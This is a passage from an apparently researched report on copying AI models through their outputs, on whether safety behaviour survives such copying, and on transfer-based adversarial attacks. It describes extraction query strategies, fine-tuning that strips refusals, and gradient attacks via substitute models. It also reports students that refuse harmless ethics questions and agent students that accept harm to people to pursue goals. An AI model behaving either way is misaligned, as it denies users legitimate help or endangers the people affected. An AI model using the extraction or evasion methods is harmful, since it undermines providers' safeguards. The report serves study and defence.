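| Find the answer in a paragraph (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |
| Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | $5 |

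Even the "Wikipedia" queries were partly nonsense. For the paragraph task, the copiers used real paragraphs but made each question by picking words from the paragraph at random and adding a question mark.

The yes-or-no copy's score overstates its skill, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Its score rose to 72.7% with 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516. Getting only labels instead of probabilities made little difference, lowering the copy's score on the sentence-pair task from 77.8% to 77.1%.

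Nonsense questions worked because the copies were built from models that could already handle English. Krishna and colleagues also tried the paragraph task with a small network whose only pretraining was in its word representations. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with the target's answers, but 58.9 when trained on the Wikipedia nonsense. The same change lowered BERT's score by only 4.5 points. Starting from XLNet, a stronger language model than BERT, raised the copy's score from 86.1 to 89.2, even though the target was a BERT model.

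Those targets belonged to the researchers, but *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes copying the commercial translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. The researchers had no access to probabilities, which most such services don't return, so they couldn't use the Kullback-Leibler loss. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a standard translation network on the German it returned.

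Researchers copied the Google, Bing and Systran translation services and scored the copies with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On news, Google's service scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing's scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran's scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. On talks, the copies scored within 0.9 points of the originals. The researchers estimated that the training data could cost as little as $10.

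The Nepali result is more informative because there is much less public data for Nepali. Google's system scored 22.1 when translating Nepali into English, the best public system scored 15.1, and the copy of Google's system scored 22.0. The copy had learned from about two million sentences that anyone could have collected, so the copier gained the benefit of Google's work on Nepali translation.

In tests on their own models, Wallace and colleagues found that a student model could learn faster from another model's translations than from professional ones. They suggest this is because machine translations are simpler and more regular. Another model's answers can therefore be better training material than human work when the task is narrow and inputs are plentiful.

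### The argument over imitation in 2023

Alpaca and several projects that followed it in 2023 aimed to copy a chatbot's whole range of skills rather than a single skill such as translation. Some developers reported coming close, and Vicuna's developers claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Some people concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT. The models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and the training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or word-pieces). The researchers collected most of the data without querying ChatGPT themselves. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that people had posted on a sharing site, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 examples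 from public chat channels.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. On tests with right answers, however, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

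One pair of answers shows how the judges could be misled. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, while the imitator's was completely wrong but sounded just as confident. Crowd workers without the relevant training can easily miss such errors. The blind comparison of Alpaca with OpenAI's model has the same weakness.

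Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a standard test. A student model trained on these improved a lot on the test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

This contrast is the strongest evidence in the paper, but some of it may be about format. The factual test accepted only answers that exactly matched the expected one, so a student trained on short answers could outscore one trained on chatty conversations simply because its answers were brief. Gudibande and colleagues also attribute some of the lost accuracy to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Format probably can't account for the whole result, because the chatbot data did not help on any test they tried. They argue that the imitation data, perhaps a thousandth of the amount used in a model's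 original training, was too little to supply the knowledge that ChatGPT had and the students lacked.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models (models before fine-tuning) than from imitation. It also accepted that imitation could save a developer with a good base model the cost of collecting human-written examples. People who quote the paper's title often leave out that second point.

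### Copying a way of reasoning

In the 2025 s1 experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled Qwen's score on a mathematics competition by training it on only 1,000 of Gemini's worked solutions. The competition was scored on correct answers, so a confident tone couldn't have raised the score. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitators mostly pick up style.

Much larger experiments had the same result. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 and six smaller models trained to imitate it. DeepSeek had made the smaller models by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces and answers from R1. On the 2024 AIME, the competition also used to test s1, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the one with 7 billion 55.5% and the one with 32 billion 72.6%. R1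 scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek also ran a useful control. It took the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. That version scored 47.0%, about 25 points below the student that had learned from R1's text. So the traces added something that the student did not reach through its own practice, at least with one training recipe in early 2025. (DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was ordinary distillation.)

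OpenThoughts, an open research project, published its data and recipe later in 2025. Its final dataset had 1.2 million examples, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME. The project ran more than a thousand smaller experiments to find which choices mattered. Filtering out answers that looked wrong gave no clear benefit, which is consistent with s1, where barely half the copied solutions were correct. The best teacher in these experiments was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, even though DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on some of the relevant benchmarks.

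These student models gained much more than those of 2023 for at least three reasons. First, mathematics and programming are fairly narrow, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that copying narrow skills works. Second, reasoning traces show the steps to an answer, which a chatbot's usual reply often leaves out. Third, the students were much better to begin with. The Qwen model in s1 was already good at mathematics, so training on the 1,000 examples could build on that skill.

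None of these experiments varied the three factors separately. But DeepSeek's students all learned from the same data, and the largest Qwen student scored more than twice as high as the smallest, which suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. The 2023 finding about broad knowledge still stands, because a mathematics competition doesn't test such knowledge.

### What scaling laws predict

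*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) studies how a student model's performance depends on its size, the amount of data it learns from and the quality of its teacher. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the results of larger ones. The runs in this study covered models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The formula predicts the student's cross-entropy on ordinary text, which measures how badly the student predicts the next word.

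In the fitted law, the student improves with more parameters and more data, with diminishing returns on both. The only property of the teacher that the law includes is its cross-entropy, so two teachers that predict text equally well should produce equally good students, even if one teacher is much larger.

A better teacher usually makes a better student, but once the teacher is too far ahead of what the student can represent or learn, improving the teacher further makes the student worse. This is called the capacity gap. It might explain OpenThoughts' result with QwQ, but the teacher's style of explanation could also matter, and cross-entropy on ordinary text wouldn't measure that.

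The law also predicts that distillation produces a better student than ordinary training on text when the teacher already exists and the student's data and computing power are limited. The advantage shrinks as both increase, and with enough of both, ordinary training does as well. If someone has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of the money. Someone copying another company's model avoids that expense because the company has already paid to train the teacher.

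These students, though, learned from the teacher's full probabilities throughout training, while a copier typically fine-tunes an already trained model on some text. The law is a reasonable guide to which students have the most to gain (weak ones with little data), but it can't be used to predict how many points a developer would gain from a million of another company's answers.

### Copying judgement and specialist knowledge

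Sun and colleagues' experiments show how much a copier can now get from few queries. Companies use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and these grades can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The team had GPT-5.4 score single answers from 1 to 10, then used the scores to infer which of two answers the judge should prefer and how it should rank three. This gave them training data for all three kinds of judgement, though they paid only for the scores. The method works because strong judges are fairly consistent. Preferences inferred from the scores matched direct comparisons about 89% of the time.

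In each round, the system selected questions unlike those already asked, questions the student scored with low confidence, and questions where irrelevant changes, such as padding an answer or swapping the order of two answers, changed the student's verdict.

The students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. On prompts from the Alpaca collection, the best student trained to copy GPT-5.4 gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.4 38.3% of the time and came within one point 59.1% of the time. When choosing between two answers, it picked the same one as GPT-5.4 77.1% of the time. For a student trained on randomly chosen questions, the corresponding figures were 25.0%, 48.7% and 56.3%. With only about 300 queries, the careful method produced a student that came within one point about half the time and matched over 70% of the pairwise choices.

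The abstract reports higher figures of 73.3% for single scores, 87.0% for pairs and 71.6% for rankings, but these are for a different target, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 73.3% also counts any score within one point of the target's, and the exact match rate was 54.0%. All of these figures measure how closely the copy matches the target's judgments, not whether either model judges well.

In separate runs, the copier also collected GPT-5.4's explanations, and the student's agreement on pairs rose to 87.7%, but its exact scores hardly changed. The explanations for the pairwise examples came from another model, Qwen3-8B, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.4.

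Copying specialist knowledge calls for a different way of choosing questions, because the copier may not know what to ask. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) simulate a copier who trains a student model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on GPT-4.1's answers to between 100 and 2,000 queries about medicine, finance or law. The copier picks out names and concepts from each answer and asks about those next, giving priority to those the student predicts least well. Dai and Dong then measure how often the student's answers match GPT-4.1's on professional exam questions and similar tests.

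The choice of questions matters a great deal here, because facts don't generalise the way a method does. Dai and Dong give the example of humoral pathology, an obsolete theory of disease. A student model could learn a lot about it from GPT-4.1 and be no better at answering questions about modern medicine. Their paper is mainly about a defence that exploits this weakness.

Similar experiments have targeted programming. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier attack on GPT-3.5, in which the copiers asked for code in several styles, checked the replies, discarded the poor ones and fine-tuned medium-sized code models on the rest. A copier can often check code automatically by running it, so code, like mathematics, is easier to filter than legal advice or an essay.

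### Six attacks on the same target

These studies are hard to compare because each has its own teacher, student, questions and tests. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that holds most of these constant. The teacher is Llama-3.3-70B and every student starts as Llama-3.1-8B. Both are open-weight models that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The copier sees only text and gets 1,000 queries. Most of the questions come from a pool of 80% real requests to chatbots and 20% exam-style questions.

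They measure accuracy as the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. They measure fidelity by comparing the student's and teacher's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts, using a similarity score in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what unrelated sentences get. They also measure how much of an answer repeats itself.

| Attack | How the student learns | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher | Repetition |
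|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | From the teacher's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | From the final answer alone, cut out of the reply | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | By comparing its own attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | As SeqKD, then by learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | By trying to fool a second model that tells student from teacher | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
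| QEDKS | From full answers to questions that grow out of earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, is about as accurate as any of the others. Model Leeching matches its accuracy, but its answers sound almost nothing like the teacher's, which shows that task accuracy does not guarantee fidelity. GAD has the best score on the arithmetic test, 86.1%, but its open-ended answers are full of repetition.

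More queries barely helped SeqKD, which scored 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. The extra data also made it a worse copy of the teacher, with similarity falling to 0.139 and repetition rising to 0.464 at 10,000 queries. Model Leeching's accuracy dropped from 61.7% with 100 queries to 56.3% with 10,000.

The attacks probably copied hardly anything, so the results don't show that 100 queries are enough. Liu and colleagues don't report the student's score before training, but SeqKD went through its data once and adjusted the student after every 32 examples. With 100 queries, that makes at most four small adjustments, so 60.7% is probably close to the student's starting score. If so, the best attack at 1,000 queries added less than one percentage point. The similarity of about 0.34 may also have been there from the start, since the two models come from the same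 family.

The ranking also changes with the models. The benchmark tested defences on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student that had not been tuned to follow instructions. With no defence in place, QEDKS came first with 63.3%, while SeqKD and SODA scored about 57.6%. QEDKS may have led just because it trained the student more intensively. In the attacks' published settings, its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the student, was ten times SeqKD's, and it went through the data twice.

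The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to measure extraction than about how much a copier can gain. Meta had already fine-tuned the student models, so they had little left to learn from general questions like these. The s1 students learned from a similar number of examples, but those were hard problems with long solutions.

### Where copies fall short

Copies tend to agree less with their targets on inputs unlike those they will normally receive. Krishna and colleagues' copy of the paragraph reader scored 86.6 for agreement with its target on ordinary questions, but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions made in the same way as its training data. Some of this apparent failure comes from the nonsense questions having no sensible answer. Five versions of the original, trained on the same data from different random starting points, scored only 53.0 for agreement with one another on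 nonsense questions, so the copy was closer to its target than those versions were to each other.

Missing knowledge is a more serious limit. A student model that has learned to lay out a medical argument can still lack the facts, because it gets them only from its own training and the teacher's answers. To copy a broad range of facts, the copier has to ask the teacher about all of them. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT from a weak base model would take a dataset much closer in size to the original training data, and they doubted it was worth the effort.

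Long tasks are also difficult because small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78% of its attempts, while a student that gets 98% right finishes only 36%. The two would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. Real systems can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, but a student trained only on the teacher's successful work has seen few mistakes to repair.

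LoRD, SODA and GAD partly address this by training on the student's own attempts. They gained little or nothing in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but its accuracy tests consist of short questions, where such training helps least. It should matter most for agent skills, such as using a browser or fixing a large program over several hours, but none of the experiments in this section measures how well those skills transfer. The closest evidence is OpenAI's internal comparison, in which one student's training data included the teacher's visible use of tools.

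### Why a large developer's gain may be different

Laboratory studies usually compare a student model with the same model before it was trained on the teacher's answers. But a large AI company that didn't use a rival's answers would spend the same time and money on human experts, reinforcement learning or answers from its own earlier models. Suppose training on a rival's answers raises a model's test score from 30% to 60%, but the company's other methods would have raised it to 57%. A laboratory study would report a gain of 30 percentage points, although the model scored only 3 points higher than it would have with the other methods.

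DeepSeek's control is closer to the right comparison because both versions started from the same model. Training on the teacher's text beat reinforcement learning by about 25 points, but even there, the student was far weaker than the teacher. A company whose own model is nearly as good as the rival's has less to learn from each answer. It also has plenty of data and computing power, and Busbridge and colleagues' law predicts that distillation loses its advantage under those conditions.

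Laboratory results could also underestimate how much of a model's skill a company can copy. A company can collect millions of answers from several teachers, aim its questions at its own model's weak points and pay people to check the results. It can also use a rival's model as a grader during reinforcement learning, so that the student never trains on the rival's text. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that even a copied grader could do some of this grading, though they didn't use theirs to train another model.

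A company would have to train its model twice to measure directly how much it gains from a rival's answers, once with those answers and once with the same budget spent on something else. Few outsiders could afford to do this at full scale, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish the result.

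## Experiments on whether safeguards and other traits pass to the copy

Anthropic claims that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but offers no experiment to support this. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further in a 2026 memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

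Experiments on copying can test only Anthropic's claim, which is about what copying does by itself. Kratsios's claim is about what a copier may choose to do afterwards. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try that, including people who downloaded an open-weight model instead of copying one.

### Why a copy might lose caution or gain it

Account checks and the filters that screen requests and answers are separate from the model and stay with the provider, so training a copy on the model's answers can't reproduce them. The only safeguard that could pass to the copy is the caution trained into the original model's parameters.

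A student learns to refuse from its teacher only if the data contain refusals. Someone copying mathematical skill sends mathematics problems, which the teacher has no reason to refuse, and copiers usually discard any refusals they do get, so the student is never trained to match the teacher's response to a harmful request. A student can also become more capable of harm even when the data contain no harmful requests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model can close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in the area they tested.

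But caution can also show up in ordinary answers. A medical model may add a warning about doses or tell the reader to see a doctor, and a student trained on thousands of such answers could pick up the habit. The student may also start with its own safeguards, because developers train most open-weight chat models to refuse harmful requests. So a copy can fail to learn its teacher's caution, or lose its own, or both.

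As with skills, a good test compares the trained student with its teacher and with the student before training. It also includes a control, which is the same student trained on the same questions but with answers from another source. Without that control, researchers can't tell whether the teacher's answers weakened the student's safeguards or any fine-tuning would have.

### A medical model and its copy

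Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, using no harmful requests. Training took 16 hours on one data-centre chip, and they estimated the cost at about $12.

They then gave all three models 50 harmful medical requests they had written themselves and about 5,000 generated by another model. An automated classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

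| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (5,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, untouched | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, trained on Meditron's answers | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The copy gave more unsafe answers than either of the other models on both sets. But the table must count at least 26 of Meditron's 50 answers as both refusals and unsafe, because it lists 43 refusals and 33 unsafe answers. The classifier may have labeled answers unsafe because of the subject of the request.

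The two measures also support different conclusions. Judged by refusals, the teacher was cautious and the copy lost nearly all of that caution. But the teacher already gave more unsafe answers than the untouched LLaMA on the 50 requests, and the copy gave more still. The copy's labels matched Meditron's on 40 of the 50 requests and the untouched LLaMA's on only 28, so it seems more likely that the copy picked up its teacher's faults than that it lost its safeguards.

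The experiment has no control either. Jahan and Sun didn't train LLaMA on medical answers from any other source, so they can't separate the effect of distillation from that of fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning is a plausible cause, because training on just 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one dataset raised the unsafe rate from 46% to 68%. It's also unclear how much the copy learned from Meditron. On one standard measure of similarity in meaning, the untouched LLaMA was closer to Meditron (0.495) than the copy was (0.416), though the copy was slightly closer on a second measure.

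### Distillation against ordinary fine-tuning

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran the missing comparison on general chat models. They started with three small open-weight models that already refused most harmful requests and trained two versions of each on the same set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while the other also learned to match the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The figures give the share of requests each model complied with on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests.

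| Student | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
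| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and distillation both made every student less safe. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly more damage than distillation to Qwen, and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. On HarmBench, distillation did clearly more damage to Llama and somewhat more to Gemma.

Formatting made a large difference. The figures above come from training data laid out as a chat, with the usual markers around each turn. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench after distillation was 19.2% instead of 51.4%. Someone copying a chatbot to make another chatbot would probably keep the chat layout and so see the larger loss.

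These student models had access to the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider rarely gets. Still, the comparison suggests that fine-tuning on harmless text could have caused much of the safety loss in Jahan and Sun's experiment. If so, Anthropic may well be right that safeguards weaken, but a company could see a similar loss if it fine-tuned an open-weight model on answers from its own staff.

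### Training on cautious answers

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the seemingly obvious remedy of putting refusals into the training data. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, and fine-tuned three open-weight models on its replies. They then tested the students on a separate set of harmful prompts, where o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

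All three student models gave unsafe answers more often. Gemma's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not a statistically significant change.

An automated judge classed only 57% of the replies as simple refusals. Another 33% were "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without revealing anything dangerous. A small student model may learn from these to engage with the subject but not where to stop. Removing the boundary answers reduced the loss of safety, and two student models ended up safer than they had started. The student models also got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points, so general forgetting probably caused some of the loss of safety.

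A developer can pass on safeguards more effectively by designing the training to do so. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher model altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Its students learned the safety behaviour without the needless refusals. Someone copying a closed model can't alter the teacher in this way.

Caution can also pass to the copy unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In one test of whether prompts could extract private information, the distilled model leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned model. But the distilled model refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5%, and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts.

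### Passing on a willingness to accept harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) provide the cleanest evidence that a teacher model's character affects its students. They made two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. All three models answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three answered correctly, so the students' data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

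They trained students from three other model families or generations on these answers, then put each student in charge of imaginary operations where it had to choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, 45.6% after learning from the original and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a student built on IBM's Granite, the corresponding figures were 51.5%, 44.7% and 28.1%.

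The questions were identical and the answers all correct, so fine-tuning in general can't explain these gaps. They came from the choice of teacher, which could make a student more or less cautious. The drawback was that the more cautious students also turned down profitable actions that threatened only property.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of words and word-pieces where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. Most were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving this 2% out of training shrank the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap.

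The effect was much weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, whose Granite students barely differed from one another. The students' refusals of openly harmful requests also did not consistently follow their teachers'. A copy may pick up its teacher's attitude to risk in business decisions without picking up its refusal to help with weapons.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out every reply that contains anything but numbers. The experimenter then trains a student model on the remaining lists, without showing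 it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" far more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models when the student started from the same model as the teacher.

They also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J·Δ, where J is a table showing how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

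s = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ,

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements entry by entry and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

Δ·s = η·‖J·Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in that direction, whatever the inputs are about.

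A simple example is a model with two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. The model outputs the number a + b, and the strength of its preference for cats is b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises b to 1, which also changes its output from 0 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained only on the teacher's numbers. These numbers don't show which parameter changed, so training raises both equally, to 0.5. The student then outputs the same numbers as the teacher and has half its preference for cats.

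Suppose another company's model also writes numbers according to a + b, but its liking for cats depends on a − b. The same training again raises both parameters to 0.5, so the liking for cats stays at 0.

The proof requires J to be the same for both models, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives from their shared starting point. The proof also covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over a long training run.

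Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually faded when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, think the cause is broader. Training methods that restrict how freely a model can change, including LoRA, seem to strengthen the effect. With 25,800 number lists, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained and 87% of the time when it had the smallest LoRA additions. More lists also strengthened the effect, which matters because a large copying campaign collects far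 more data than a laboratory does.

### Copies made across companies

A company that trains its own model on a rival's answers usually has a different starting model, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much this matters for animal preferences that a teacher model passes to a student model through numbers. When both shared a starting model from the small Pythia family, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When one came from Pythia and the other from OLMo, a different family, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. Preferences can therefore pass without a shared starting model, but the effect is usually much weaker.

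Skills seem to follow the same pattern. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters. In the best case, a student built on the same Qwen model improved its letter-counting score from about 27% to 59.8%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training.

Copiers train on ordinary prose, not random numbers, and prose has room for attitudes, emphasis and choice of words. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, passed between model families through everyday answers even after a filter had removed every mention of the country. Later checks found faint traces of the preference in the text, and human readers could often spot them. Tang and Yen's student models also came from different starting models than their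 teachers.

A company copying Claude probably has little to gain or fear from subliminal learning, though its model could still absorb some of Claude's attitudes from the content of Claude's outputs. The risk of subliminal learning is greater for a developer who distils a model into another version of itself, or for someone copying a fine-tuned version of a model that anyone can download.

### What remains untested

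*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models check whether skills survive but not whether safety does. The experiments that do test safety have mostly used small student models. Tang and Yen's had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' largest had 14 billion. Nobody has shown that safeguards survive copying better in larger models, though larger models may forget less when they learn something new.

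Each of these students also had one teacher at a time. A large developer might mix its own data with answers from several rivals' models, which refuse different things. The student could then refuse more than some of its teachers and less than others, or learn to refuse only what all of them refused.

Most developers also do their own safety training before release, and its effect on a copy is hard to predict. Tang and Yen tried two common methods on students of the original teacher and students of the harm-accepting teacher. Training the students to prefer safer answers over less safe ones made them more cautious, although the students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than the others. Fine-tuning the students on examples of safe answers made them less cautious, and they avoided harm in only 3% to 8% of cases.

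No one has published a controlled test of a model that a company is accused of copying from Claude. Comparing the model's refusals with Claude's wouldn't be enough, because the developer's own choices also affect what it refuses. The test would need a second version of the model trained without Claude's answers, which only the accused company could train.

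## Experiments that use a substitute model to find a target's errors

Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Someone who wants a hosted model to make mistakes can search for these inputs using a substitute model, which they hold and can study freely. Many adversarial examples made for one model also cause errors in other models, which researchers call transfer.

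### How a small change flips a label

Take a classifier with two features that labels an input "stop sign" when

3x₁ − 2x₂

is above zero, and "other" when it isn't. The input (1.0, 1.3) scores 0.4, so it counts as a stop sign. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. They lower x₁, which has a positive weight, and raise x₂, which has a negative one. The new input, (0.9, 1.4), scores −0.1, and the label flips.

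If each feature can change by up to ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. A photograph has thousands of features, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

The attacker then sends the same two inputs to a classifier they have never examined, which computes 2.5x₁ − 1.8x₂. Its score falls from 0.16 to −0.27, so the attack transfers. The attack doesn't transfer to a classifier that computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 5.4, whose score falls only from 0.2 to 0.1. Raising x₂ increases this score, which cancels most of the effect of lowering x₁.

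A neural network has no single weight for each input, but its gradient does the same job. The gradient shows how quickly the model's error grows as each input number increases. A common attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J(x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, so the attacker needs a model of their own.

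### Training a substitute from labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model using only the labels that a target classifier returned. To create the target, they uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers. The resulting classifier was 94.97% accurate. The team could send it images and read the labels but knew nothing about its design.

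They began the attack with 150 digits that MetaMind hadn't used for training. They asked the classifier to label these and trained a small network on the answers. Next, they used the small network's gradient to find the direction in which its output changed fastest around each image, moved each image one step that way, and asked for labels for the new images too. Each round doubled the collection and added images that helped the substitute learn where the target's labels changed. Random noise didn't work as a source of questions. (Krishna and colleagues' random words did work, but their copies started from a model that already knew English.)

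After six rounds, the substitute got 81.20% of test digits right. The team used it to make 10,000 adversarial examples, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong. A change of 0.3 is large, but the team reported that people could still recognise the digits. The team also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This substitute required 6,400 labels and was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier still got 78.72% of its adversarial examples wrong.

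A test on traffic signs also found little connection between a substitute's accuracy and its usefulness to the attacker. One substitute was 60.12% accurate and two others were each 71.42% accurate, yet adversarial examples from the less accurate one transferred about as well or better. The attacker needs a substitute that errs on the same inputs as the target, as with the inaccurate copy of the spam filter.

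The team then attacked digit classifiers that it had Amazon and Google train. Using logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries per target, it made Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. Neural-network substitutes trained with the same number of queries did somewhat worse, at 87.44% and 84.50%. Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, which probably helped the attacker.

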